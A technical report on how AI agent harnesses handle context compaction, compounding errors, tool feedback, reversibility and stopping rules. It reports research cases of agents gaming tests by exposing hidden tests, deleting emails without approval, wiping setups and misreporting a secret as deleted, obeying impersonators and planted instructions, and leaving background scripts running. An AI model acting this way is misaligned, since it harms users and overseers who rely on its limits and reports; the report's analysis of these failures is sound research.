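Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how often this happens. In one of their tests, agents had to rebuild a command-line program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. The first message included three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no wrapping the original in new code. Whenever the record reached a set length, the harness replaced it with the model's own summary. The summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, and a second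 model checked which rules the summary still contained. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65.

The losses accumulate because each summary is based on the previous one, so a rule left out once cannot return. They also varied by model, with the average summary leaving out 2.73 rules for GPT-5.3-Codex, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Because only runs with many compactions contribute to the later averages, some of the rise over a run may come from which models compact most often.

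The task scores barely reflected any of this. Salle and colleagues started compaction at different lengths, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed about the same. GPT-5.3-Codex was an exception on one benchmark, where early compaction lowered its score from about 0.60 to 0.38. In these benchmarks the goal never changes and the work is saved in files, so the agent can recover nearly everything that affects its score. A developer who tested a compaction method on them could easily conclude that it was harmless. However, the missing rules didn't explain the cheating that occurred, because it began before the first compaction.

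Salle and colleagues also looked at 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summaries kept 81% of the instructions. They lost only 6% of those about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that models include in a summary what they need to continue the task, and that prohibitions are rarely needed for that.

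Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a much lower figure in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They inserted "side constraints", such as a request to show drafts before sending anything, near the start of records about 100,000 tokens long. The compaction methods they tested kept 17% of these constraints on average, and keeping only the five most recent turns preserved essentially none. This was a harder test than the real sessions because many of the records were unrelated conversations joined together, most of the summarising models were small, and instructions about what to build didn't count. The 81% is probably a better guide to coding agents in general, but the real sessions suggest a figure closer to two thirds for prohibitions.

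Wang and colleagues then tested whether losing a constraint changes what the agent does, prompted by a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails. Their agent, built on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, had to suggest emails to delete but take no action until told to. In all 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the researchers sent a scripted message to continue, which did not approve any deletions, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the constraint in 25 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those. It deleted emails in 28 of the other 75.

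Repeating the constraint right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Storing constraints outside the summary is a more systematic fix. Wang and colleagues built a program that extracts them from the record and appends them to every compacted context, which raised constraint retention above 90%. The program wouldn't help with other kinds of loss. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) finds that agents are more likely to stop early when a summary presents tentative evidence as settled or leaves out progress they had made.

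### Whether small errors add up

Mistakes tend to stay in a growing record, even though instructions can disappear from it. According to a well-known argument, long runs are bound to fail even if each step is very reliable. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and a single failed step ruins the run, a run of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. For $p = 0.99$ and $n = 100$, that is about 37%.

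Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, take similar assumptions from a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and solve for the length of the run. The number of steps at which the success rate falls to $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a success rate of 50%, a model with $p = 0.99$ can manage 69 steps, and one with $p = 0.999$ can manage 693. By this argument, any given model is unlikely to complete a long enough run, but an improvement of less than one percentage point per step can make the feasible run ten times as long.

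The main objection is that agents get feedback and can correct themselves, as with the missing `python` in the bug fix. If an agent repairs a fraction $r$ of its slips, the probability of an unrepaired slip at each step is $(1-p)(1-r)$, and the run succeeds with probability

$$\bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

If the agent repairs nine slips in ten, 100 steps at $p = 0.99$ succeed about 90% of the time instead of 37%.

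*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found repair rates lower than nine in ten. It identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs. Without help, agents later repaired 54.8% of the errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% of those in web tasks. The table shows the formula's results with these rates, still assuming that 1% of steps go wrong.

| Slips repaired | Source of the rate | Success over 100 steps |
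|---|---|---|
| 0% | The original argument | 37% |
| 32.8% | Web tasks | 51% |
| 54.8% | Desktop tasks | 64% |
| 65.9% | Desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 only | 71% |
| 90% | Hypothetical | 90% |

The models in these recordings were not the latest. On desktop tasks where all the models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% of its errors, compared with 43.8% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so current models may well do better. Repairs usually took two or three steps, but the slowest took 78.

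Duan and colleagues' results also suggest that one unrepaired error does not always ruin a run. Agents completed 20.6% of the tasks in which they repaired none of their errors, so some errors must have been harmless. They completed only 60.0% of the tasks in which they repaired every identifiable error, so repairing those errors did not guarantee success.

Repair also depends on the tool results showing that something went wrong. A missing program produces an error message, but a `sed` command that matches nothing produces no output. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models don't reliably improve their reasoning when they try to correct it without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. The 90% figure is therefore more plausible for code the agent can run and test than for a report nobody checks.

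### Whether earlier mistakes cause new ones

The formula also assumes that $p$ stays constant during a run. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task too simple for poor planning or missing knowledge to explain mistakes. They gave each model a dictionary that matched five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half its runs.

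Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The longer context or the model's own wrong answers in it could have caused this. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, controlling the share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an inherited error couldn't lower the score by itself.

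With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone was not much of a problem for them. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models were no less susceptible to it. A system trained to continue text in a likely way would be expected to behave like this, since a list full of wrong sums is more likely to continue with another wrong sum.

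Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right answer instead of continuing the pattern, or that the harness may help by removing their earlier reasoning from the context. Nearly all current agents use reasoning models, so self-conditioning may be largely a problem of the past.

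Later work suggests that this is too optimistic. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a problem and a wrong solution, and told them to check the solution before writing their own. On 13 hard problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the wrong solution lowered the score of the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b from 52% to 19%. GPT-5 fell from 88% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94% to 90%, though with so few problems these two drops could be partly noise. On another set of 16 problems, GPT-5 did slightly better with the wrong solution than without it. The effect was clear for the open-weight models, and it persisted when the models were told in the prompt that the solution was wrong.

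The two results are compatible, because the mistakes in the context were of different kinds. An old total in Sinha and colleagues' task gives the model only a number to use in the next addition, whereas a failed solution contains a whole approach to the same problem. Cheng and colleagues found that the models' new attempts on an arithmetic puzzle resembled the failed ones in structure. An agent debugging a program is mostly in the second situation, with several failed attempts to fix the same bug in its context. *Pigeonholing* (2026) similarly finds that the more failures a model's context contains, the more likely the model is to repeat them.

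Wang, An and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on an agent in *The Cost of Failure*, using Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, the text game about household chores. When they compared runs, the model succeeded in 40.1% of runs without a failed action and 8.2% of runs with at least one. This gap is weak evidence that failed actions cause failure, because difficult tasks produce both more errors and more failures. So they stopped runs partway through and inserted one to three failed actions with their error messages, leaving the game state and the number of remaining moves unchanged. As a control, they inserted neutral text of the same length.

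Three failed actions lowered the success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points, but the same amount of neutral text lowered it by nearly 6. Across all the variants, the failures lowered it by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did. This difference matters for a model that succeeds less than a third of the time overall, but it explains only a small part of the 32-point gap between runs with and without errors. Most of that gap probably comes from the difficulty of the tasks.

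In ALFWorld, removing the latest failed action from the record raised the success rate by 2 to 2.5 points, although some of that gain would come from the shorter context. In the bug fix, though, the failed step contained the only evidence that the computer had no program called `python`. If the harness had deleted that step, the model would probably have issued the same command again. A good summary would keep that fact and leave out the failed attempt, but the model writing it would have to judge correctly which parts of a failure will matter later.

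## Feedback from search, code execution and messages

The error about the missing `python` helped because it identified the fault exactly and arrived within a second. Web searches and emails rarely give feedback that clear, and a wrong email can do more lasting harm than a wrong search.

| | Search | Code execution | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the call change anything outside? | Rarely | Depends on the command | Always |
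| Can the change be undone? | Usually nothing to undo | Often, if a copy exists | No, only corrected |
| How clear is the feedback? | Shows what a page contains, but not whether it is true or complete | Errors and failed tests point to specific faults | "Sent" at first, then perhaps a reply in ordinary language |
| Who controls the reply? | The search engine and the authors of the pages | Mostly the user's own code and computer | The recipient |

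Some tools come with partial answers to these questions. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a common standard for connecting tools to agents, lets developers attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a call is safe to repeat, and whether it reaches people or systems outside a closed environment. If a developer leaves out a hint, it defaults to the riskier answer. None of the hints covers how clear the tool's feedback is. They can also be false, since a developer can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files.

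### Search

Suppose a user asks a research agent which libraries in a county lend out telescopes. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives its agent a typical rule for such a job. After every result, the model must write some reasoning and then either one tool call, if it needs more evidence, or the final answer.

The model starts by searching for "library telescope loan" and the name of the county. Two of the results link to libraries that lend telescopes. It opens one and reads that a local astronomy club donated them. It then adds the club's name to its query and finds a club page from 2023 that lists five libraries. It opens the five catalogues one after another, sees that four still offer a telescope, and writes an answer naming those four. The model could not have planned the second query at the start, because it learned the club's name from a page it found through the first search.

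A search engine returns links for almost any query and doesn't indicate when there are no more relevant ones. If an agent has found five libraries that bought their own telescopes, nothing in the run rules out a sixth, and more searching might not either. When a query finds nothing useful, there may be no sixth library, or the library's website may call the telescope an "optical instrument".

*DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark with misleading evidence, describes research as a "stopped search process". At each step, the model outputs either a query or a decision to stop, drawing both from the same distribution and using only the text found so far. But whether the evidence is sufficient depends on the correct answer, which is not in the context. When labelling research runs, *RIVO* (2026) counts the evidence as sufficient once it supports every essential claim in the known correct answer. This works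 for building a dataset, but an agent can't use the same test during a search because it doesn't have the correct answer.

Developers therefore use substitutes. In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026), the main condition for stopping is that searches have found almost no new documents for many rounds, with repeated similar queries as supporting evidence. These signs show that a search is stuck, not that it is finished. An agent that keeps searching for "telescope" will stop finding new pages even if its research is incomplete. The method partly accounts for this because it favors changing direction over stopping when parts of the question remain uncovered.

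*Don't Stop Early* (2026) has the agent write down what would count as sufficient before each research step begins. In the telescope example, a good condition would be to check every library on the county's official list of branches. That makes the search finite, but many questions have no such list. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) calls reasoning about whether a search is complete "perhaps the most critical capability" for research agents. *DoGBench* (2026) also treats it as a distinct and difficult skill, and agents make both errors, stopping too early and searching for too long.

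### Code execution

Unlike a search, a test compares an agent's work with an answer that somebody wrote down beforehand. If the repair of `primes.py` had come with a test that 9 is not prime, the broken program would have failed it, and the output would have shown the function, the input, and the expected and actual values. An error message usually also includes the line where the program stopped. The agent can make a change and repeat the test within seconds, and the result seldom depends on anyone else.

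A shell command can run any program on the computer, and a Mac or Linux machine typically comes with hundreds, often more than a thousand. One command can chain several programs together, and the agent can also write and run new ones. It can fetch a web page with `curl`, delete a folder with `rm`, and send email if the machine has a mail program. If a developer removes an agent's messaging tool but leaves the shell, the agent may still be able to send messages.

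Whether a shell call is safe therefore depends on the command. The classifier in *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses both the tool's name and the call's arguments to rate how reversible a call is, and it treats any call it doesn't recognise as irreversible. Even apparently simple rules can be unsafe. For example, a database query that begins with `SELECT` normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data.

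Feedback can also be precise but test the wrong thing. The program in the bug fix prints the primes below 14. Suppose the agent had rewritten it to check only whether a number is divisible by 2 or 3. The printed list would still have been correct, because the smallest number this version gets wrong is 25, which it treats as prime. A test of that list would have passed without revealing the bug to the user.

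That could be an honest mistake, but training on test scores also rewards deliberate shortcuts. MINT Research's *Frontier Model Risks and Assurance* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning on checkable tasks favours any behaviour that raises the score, including stealing the answers. It cites METR's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to expose hidden tests and extracted source code containing an expected answer. It also cites a report by the blogger Nostalgebraist that the same model does routine software work without looking for a grader, so it doesn't seem to behave this way in every setting. An agent with a shell can often edit the tests too, so a pass is stronger evidence when the agent can't read or change them.

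### What it takes to undo a change

Write $W(s, a)$ for the state of the outside world after an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. An action that only reads leaves the state as it was, so $W(s,a) = s$. An action is reversible if some second action $b$ brings the old state back:

$$W(W(s,a),\, b) = s$$

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use essentially this definition and add two weaker categories. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can make the outcome acceptable, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee. An action is irreversible if even compensation is impossible or too expensive. They also distinguish the agent's context from the outside world. A harness can always cut the context back to an earlier step, but this doesn't undo changes to files and inboxes.

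The equation doesn't account for changes made by other people. If a colleague makes a change $u$ after the agent's mistake, the right outcome is $W(s,u)$, the old state plus the colleague's work. Restoring $s$ would delete that work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small files. After an agent edited a file and somebody else edited a different paragraph, the researchers restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the later edit in all four variants. Merging the versions paragraph by paragraph kept it, but when both edits were to the same line, someone else had to resolve the conflict.

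Waghmare and Sufi saw a worse result with Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code. If a contributor had saved a new version after the agent's, the standard undo command removed the contributor's version from the branch and left the agent's in place. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then matched its state before the agent started, so the recovery would have looked perfect in a simple check.

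For an exact undo, Waghmare and Sufi require a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen the change or acted on it. A backup can meet only the first condition. They applied a five-level scale to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol:

| Level | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 333 | 62.1% |
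| Restorable | 31 | 5.8% |
| Compensable | 18 | 3.4% |
| Hard to recover | 39 | 7.3% |
| Irreversible | 115 | 21.5% |

More than half of the tools that change anything are therefore in the irreversible group. These labels are drafts made with AI assistance, and they may overstate how reversible the tools are. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, he agreed with 75 of 148 labels and rated 67 tools less reversible than the drafts had. The sample included all 31 tools labeled "restorable", but he rated only two tools that way.

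Even reading a web page can have an irreversible effect, because the request goes to someone else's server and the address can contain text copied from a private file. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 29 recorded runs in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. A rule that requires approval before any call that writes would have paused 18 of those actions. If the rule also covered web requests made after the agent had read data, since these could leak it, it would have paused all 29.

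Few systems offer any way back. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

### Messages

Once an email arrives, the sender has no control over the recipient's copy or memory of it. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Compensable seems right for a wrong meeting time, which a second email can fix. But a correction does little for a bank account number or an insult, so a harness that can't judge the content should probably treat the email as irreversible.

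The tool result for an email shows little more than that it was sent. The useful feedback is the reply, which may come minutes or weeks later, usually long after the run has ended. Until then, the agent cannot tell whether the recipient is considering the message, is on holiday, or never saw it because it went to spam, and sending a reminder is another irreversible action.

The reply also comes from someone with their own aims, unlike the result of a software test. A supplier who is asked whether a price is fair, for example, has a reason to say yes. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) gives several examples from a small office shop run by Claudius, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models. During a vote on a name for a new agent, one employee persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". That reply entered Claudius's context just as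 a stock count from the inventory system would. The same weakness is more serious when an outsider plants instructions in a message.

### Two agents answering each other

If the recipient is another agent, its reply may start a new run that ends in another message. Suppose two agents have instructions to answer every message, and each run takes three steps. The first agent reads a message, sends an answer and stops. Its answer starts a run of the second agent, whose answer starts the first agent again. Each harness runs only half of this loop and records only short runs that ended properly. The exchange could go on forever without reaching a cap of 50 steps per run.

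This makes the loop hard to find by reading code. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned the source code of 6,549 agent projects and flagged 74 potential endless loops, including one that kept requesting a plan from a model until the answer had the right format. Such a scan can find a missing limit within a program, but two well-written harnesses could still keep replying to each other for hours.

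Two agents at Anthropic's shop did so. The company had given Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, and a channel for discussing strategy. Staff sometimes woke to find that the two had exchanged messages through the night about "eternal transcendence". Both agents used the same underlying model, so neither was likely to treat the other's enthusiasm as odd. Anthropic eventually reduced the problem with firmer instructions.

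A limit on the number of messages is more dependable than instructions. OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects models to chat services, files and other tools, now counts the messages that pass between each pair of bots. According to OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection*, the default allows 20 messages in any 60 seconds and then blocks the pair for a minute. This stops a rapid burst, but two bots that together send one message every four seconds stay within the limit and exchange 21,600 a day. For groups of agents inside OpenClaw, a second limit caps the total at four rounds and 32 turns for each incoming message.

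### "Agents of Chaos"

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested how agents with all these tools behave around real people. In February 2026 they set up six OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine, with a Discord chat server, email accounts, file storage and unrestricted shell access. Four of them (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two (Doug and Mira) on Claude Opus 4.6. A timer started each agent every half hour by default, and the agents could schedule more runs and rewrite their own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

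*How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), a page of statistics from the Agents of Chaos project, reports 335 sessions and 707 edits to text files by Ash, Doug and Mira over 22 days.

In several of the eleven case studies that Shapira and colleagues describe, agents obeyed people who had no authority over them. An agent named Ash gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher who was not its owner. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a social security number but handed over the whole email that contained it. Another researcher took the name of Ash's owner on Discord, opened a new private channel, and got Ash to delete its own memory files. A researcher impersonating the owner also got Ash to send its contacts a defamatory message about a made-up person. Ash also stored a link to rules that an outsider could edit, and followed some of the instructions later planted there.

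Other cases involved drastic or wasteful actions. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it wiped its own email setup to protect a researcher's secret. It then reported the secret deleted, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. When a researcher complained that Ash had published his name, Ash agreed to one concession after another and finally promised to leave the server. The study describes the researcher as exploiting a real privacy violation. Doug and Mira kept growing files of their conversations with a researcher, who then disabled the mail server by sending ten emails with large attachments.

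In one case, the feedback was unclear. When Quinn's replies touched on politically sensitive subjects, the model provider's service cut them off with "unknown error", so neither Quinn nor its users knew what to change. The remaining harmful case involved loops. In one successful case, Doug taught Mira to download research papers.

The loop case began with a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. It turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to create a real loop in four ways:

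- They asked Ash to check its files until nothing changed. It waited about three minutes and stopped correctly.
- They asked Ash to watch a file that each check would alter. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported "Setup Complete!" The run had ended, but the scripts continued.
- They had Ash and Flux compare notes. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux and began posting its source code, but ended the conversation after about six minutes.
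- They told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. The two kept going, and designed a protocol for coordinating agents along the way.

The two versions of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) give very different lengths for this last exchange. The first reported at least nine days and about 60,000 tokens, with the owner eventually intervening. The revised version gives about one hour on February 8, after which the agents switched off their own scheduled relay jobs, and omits the token count. The revised version links to the logs and is probably more reliable. It also makes the case much less worrying, since the agents stopped on their own after about an hour instead of continuing for nine days.

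Token use was small on either account. If 60,000 tokens covers everything the models processed, it is about 1% of the input in the earlier example of a 100-step run. The background scripts seem the more serious finding, because they came from an ordinary request and nobody had planned for them to be permanent. Similarly, in normal use, an agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept answering the same emails, because nothing in the instruction marked an email as finished. The owners eventually limited it to unread emails.

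One example is enough to show that a failure is possible, but a study of this kind can't show how common the failure is, and Shapira and colleagues don't claim that it does. The researchers were trying to cause trouble, and they went against OpenClaw's advice by letting strangers talk to agents with broad access. They describe five further cases in which the attack failed or the agents behaved well, including several refusals to forge an email. But they didn't record every failed attempt, so a success rate for the attacks can't be calculated from the eleven cases of failure and these five. The study also doesn't compare models. Ash appears in seven of the eleven cases, but that may only be because people spent more time on it.

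### One run with all three tools

In the following invented run, a user organising a workshop for 40 people asks an agent to find out what the hall costs, add $12 a head for lunch, update the budget and tell everyone their share.

| Step | Tool call | Change outside | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the hall's prices | None | Nothing to undo |
| 2 | Open the price page, which gives $900 | None | Nothing to undo |
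| 3 | Shell: copy the budget file, then enter $34.50 a person | One file changed, one added | Yes |
| 4 | Shell: check that 40 shares cover the total | None | Nothing to undo |
| **5** | **Email the 40 participants** | **40 people have the figure** | **No: irreversible from here** |

The next morning the hall's manager writes that the page shows last year's price and that the hall now costs $1,100. The correct share is $39.50, and the budget is $200 short.

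The mistake entered the run at step 2, but until step 5 the agent could have corrected it with another search. The check at step 4 passed because the arithmetic was right. After step 5, the harness can remove the wrong price from the context and restore the budget file, but the participants still have the first email, and some may already have paid.

For situations like this, Zhai and colleagues propose that the agent find the earliest action that conflicts with the new information and cannot be exactly undone, return the context to the point just before that action, compensate for what followed, and continue from there. Here the agent would return to step 4, send a correction and redo the budget. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this rule produced results about as good as restarting the whole task, which discarded 14.6 times as many completed steps. Zhai and colleagues also recommend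 putting irreversible steps as late as possible. In this run the email was already last, so the agent needed to ask the hall whether the price was current and wait for the answer before sending it.

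## Where stopping rules come from

The workshop agent's run ended soon after step 5, hours before the hall's manager wrote about the new price. The model produced a closing message with no tool call, and the harness treated that message as the end of the job. The signal that ends a run can also come from the harness's counters, a test of the work, or a person.

| Source of the signal | Typical rules | What the rule depends on |
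|---|---|---|
| The model | A reply with no tool call, a marker word, a call to a "finish" tool | What the model predicts from the context |
| The harness | Caps on steps, tokens, time or money; a repetition detector | Counters and the record of past calls |
| A completion check | Tests that must pass, a queue that must be empty | The real state of the files or the queue |
| A person | A stop button | What the person has noticed |

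Most harnesses combine several of these. A completion check usually works as a veto: when the model stops, the harness runs the check and calls the model again if the check fails. A cap or a stop button needs nobody's agreement. Write $M_t$ for a model-issued stop at step $t$, $C_t$ for a passed check, $H_t$ for a harness limit and $P_t$ for a person's stop. The stopping condition $R_t$ is then

$$R_t = (M_t \wedge C_t) \vee H_t \vee P_t$$

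In a harness without a completion check, $C_t$ is always true, and the model's output alone can end the run.

### The rules in three products

Developers who don't want to write their own harness can use a ready-made one, such as OpenAI's Agents SDK, the open-source Strands Agents, or Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, which packages the loop from Claude Code. The names of their limits use "turn" for what this report calls a step.

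| | Claude Agent SDK | OpenAI Agents SDK | Strands Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ending | An output with no tool calls | Text of the required type and no tool calls | The stop reason "end turn" |
| Caps the developer can set | Steps, dollars | Steps | Steps, output tokens, total tokens |
| What the developer's program gets at the cap | A result marked as an error | An exception, `MaxTurnsExceeded` | A stop reason that names the limit |

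In the Claude Agent SDK, the closing message counts as a step. The bug fix in `primes.py` took three commands, so it needs a cap of at least four steps. With a cap of three, the program would be fixed and the correct list of primes would be in the context, but the SDK would return the error `error_max_turns` instead of a closing message. With a cap of two, the run would end after the edit, and the last result would be the error about the missing `python`.

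The spending cap is approximate. The harness can count an output's cost only when the output arrives, so the total can exceed the cap by the cost of one output, plus whatever any subagents spend before they stop. Spending accumulates over the whole conversation, but the step count can restart. If the user sends a message while the agent is busy and the run then hits the step cap, the harness starts a new count for the waiting message.

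OpenAI's rule about output type matters when a developer has asked for something like a list of dates instead of free text. OpenAI's *Running agents* also shows how to replace the exception raised at the step limit with a prepared answer, such as an apology that the agent couldn't finish in time. The user then receives a final message that the model didn't write. A newer version of the guide recommends treating a request for human approval as a pause in the run, which keeps the step count intact. OpenAI lists step limits separately, among the failures.

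### Stop reasons

These harnesses rely on a lower-level signal from the model's server. Each time Claude finishes an output, the server attaches one of seven stop reasons, which Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* defines:

| Stop reason | Why the output ended | What the harness should do |
|---|---|---|
| `end_turn` | The model completed its reply | Use the reply |
| `tool_use` | The model issued a tool call | Execute the call and continue |
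| `stop_sequence` | The model produced a string the developer had chosen | Check which string it was |
| `max_tokens` | The output reached the request's limit | Raise the limit or ask for the rest |
| `model_context_window_exceeded` | The context window is full | Treat the output as cut off |
| `pause_turn` | A tool loop on Anthropic's server reached its own cap, by default ten rounds | Send the output back so that the loop can go on |
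| `refusal` | A safety classifier intervened | Try another model |

A stop reason indicates why one output ended, but the harness still has to determine whether to end the run. A short sample loop in the same documentation continues after `tool_use` and returns the output for any other stop reason. If a long report hit the token limit halfway through, this loop would return the incomplete report as the final response, and only a program that checked the stop reason would detect the cutoff. Strands Agents ends the run with an error when output hits the token limit.

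Other companies classify stops differently. In Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API*, the value `STOP` means that the model either ended naturally or produced a stop string the developer chose, so developers can't tell which from that field alone. Google's models also have a code for too many tool calls in a row, according to the documentation of React Native Firebase, a third-party library. This is a harness limit on the provider's side, so a developer could reach it without having set a cap.

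### Goals

Coding agents now let users keep the model working after it first tries to stop. In Claude Code, the user types `/goal` and a condition, such as "all tests in this folder pass". Each time the main model stops, the harness sends the condition and the conversation to a smaller model, which returns one of three verdicts with a reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", the main model receives the reason as guidance and continues working. A verdict of "met" or "impossible" clears the goal.

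The smaller model can't run commands or open files, so Anthropic advises users to choose conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate, such as a specific test command succeeding. Having a fresh model judge the work should help if the main model tends to declare the work finished too early. But the judge reads the same transcript, so a test that checked the wrong thing will mislead it too. To check completion directly, a developer can attach a script that the harness runs whenever the model tries to stop.

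Codex also has a goal mode, in which the agent judges its own work. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the goal text is both the first prompt and the standard for completion. In *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison writes that the loop continues until Codex evaluates the goal as complete or a token budget runs out. He found that the feature consisted mainly of two prompts that the harness inserts at the end of a turn.

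A user can write a limit into a Claude Code goal, such as "or stop after 20 turns". Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) presents this as a maximum number of turns, but according to the reference documentation for `/goal`, the smaller model judges the clause from the conversation, so the turn count is that model's estimate. The Claude Code harness also halts the loop and returns control to the user if several turns pass without any tool use. This rule catches an agent that keeps replying to the smaller model without doing anything, but not one that keeps issuing useless commands.

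### A survey of 17 frameworks

In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) looked up how 17 widely used agent frameworks decide whether to continue. In normal use, 13 rely on a signal that the model generates and three use ordinary code. The remaining framework's documentation doesn't explain how a run normally ends.

| What normally ends a run | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| An output with no tool call | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, LangChain, LangGraph, Vercel AI SDK, Agno |
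| A call to a "finish" tool | smolagents, Google ADK, AutoGPT (classic version) |
| A marker word in the text | CAMEL, AutoGen |
| A model signal of undocumented form | MetaGPT, Mastra |
| The framework's own code | LlamaIndex Workflows, Semantic Kernel, Dify |
| Not documented | CrewAI |

Some entries required judgement. LangGraph, for example, also lets developers write their own stopping conditions in code, and AutoGen offers several options, including the marker used in its tutorials.

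Marker words are the crudest of these. CAMEL's loop ends when a message contains the string `CAMEL_TASK_DONE`, so even a message saying it is too early to write `CAMEL_TASK_DONE` would end the run. A "finish" tool avoids this problem because the harness parses it as a call. The most common rule needs no explicit signal and ends the run at any output without a tool call, including a remark such as "Now I'll run the tests".

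Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks to cover the field rather than sampling them, so 13 of 17 doesn't estimate how common the pattern is. The count also depends on when they stopped adding frameworks. The last five, added on September 2, all rely on the model, and without them the figure would have been eight of 12. Delegating the decision to the model still seems to be normal practice, since the list includes the kits from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

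Wang and colleagues read the source code of five further products, including voice assistants and the home-automation system Home Assistant. All five check the model's output for tool calls, and three also cap the number of steps. The caps vary widely across the two groups. Semantic Kernel allows five steps by default, Home Assistant ten, Vercel's kit 20, and the coding agent OpenHands 500. In the voice framework Pipecat, a tool that returns an empty result triggers no further call to the model, so a developer can end a run from inside a tool.

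OpenHands also shows how a status label can hide why a run ended. It defines "finished" as having completed the task, and a separate detector assigns "stuck" to runs that are looping or unable to proceed. But if the model writes text without a tool call, OpenHands records the run as finished, even if the text is a remark made halfway through the work.

### Where the model's tendency to stop comes from

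With rules like these, the length of a run depends largely on how likely the model is to leave out a tool call. Let $h_t$ be that probability at step $t$, given that the run has lasted that long. If nothing else ends the run, the probability that it goes past step $n$ is

$$P(T > n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - h_t)$$

When $h_t$ is 2% at every step, runs last 50 steps on average, and when it is 1% they last 100. A change in training that lowers $h_t$ by only one percentage point can therefore double the average length of a run.

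A model first learns when to stop from ordinary text. During pre-training, developers usually mark the end of each document with a special token, so the model learns which kinds of sentence tend to come last. Imitation training then adapts this habit to agents by also training the model to produce the special tokens that end a tool call or a final answer. The model becomes likely to finish at the point where the people or agents in the training transcripts finished, whether that was after the tests passed or right after editing the file.

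Patterns in the current context also affect when a model stops. Claude sometimes returns an empty reply of two or three tokens after a tool result. Anthropic traces this to harnesses that add a line of text after every tool result. This creates a pattern in which the user always speaks next, and Claude ends its output to fit it. The remedy is to send the tool result without added text.

Reinforcement learning changes $h_t$ according to what the developers reward. Suppose a run scores 1 for success and loses $\lambda$ for each step. One more step then raises the expected score only if it raises the chance of success by more than $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.002$, running a test that raises the chance of success by 1 percentage point improves the expected score, but rereading a file for a gain of 0.1 percentage points lowers it. With no penalty, almost any extra step is worth taking, so training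 does little to encourage stopping before the cap.

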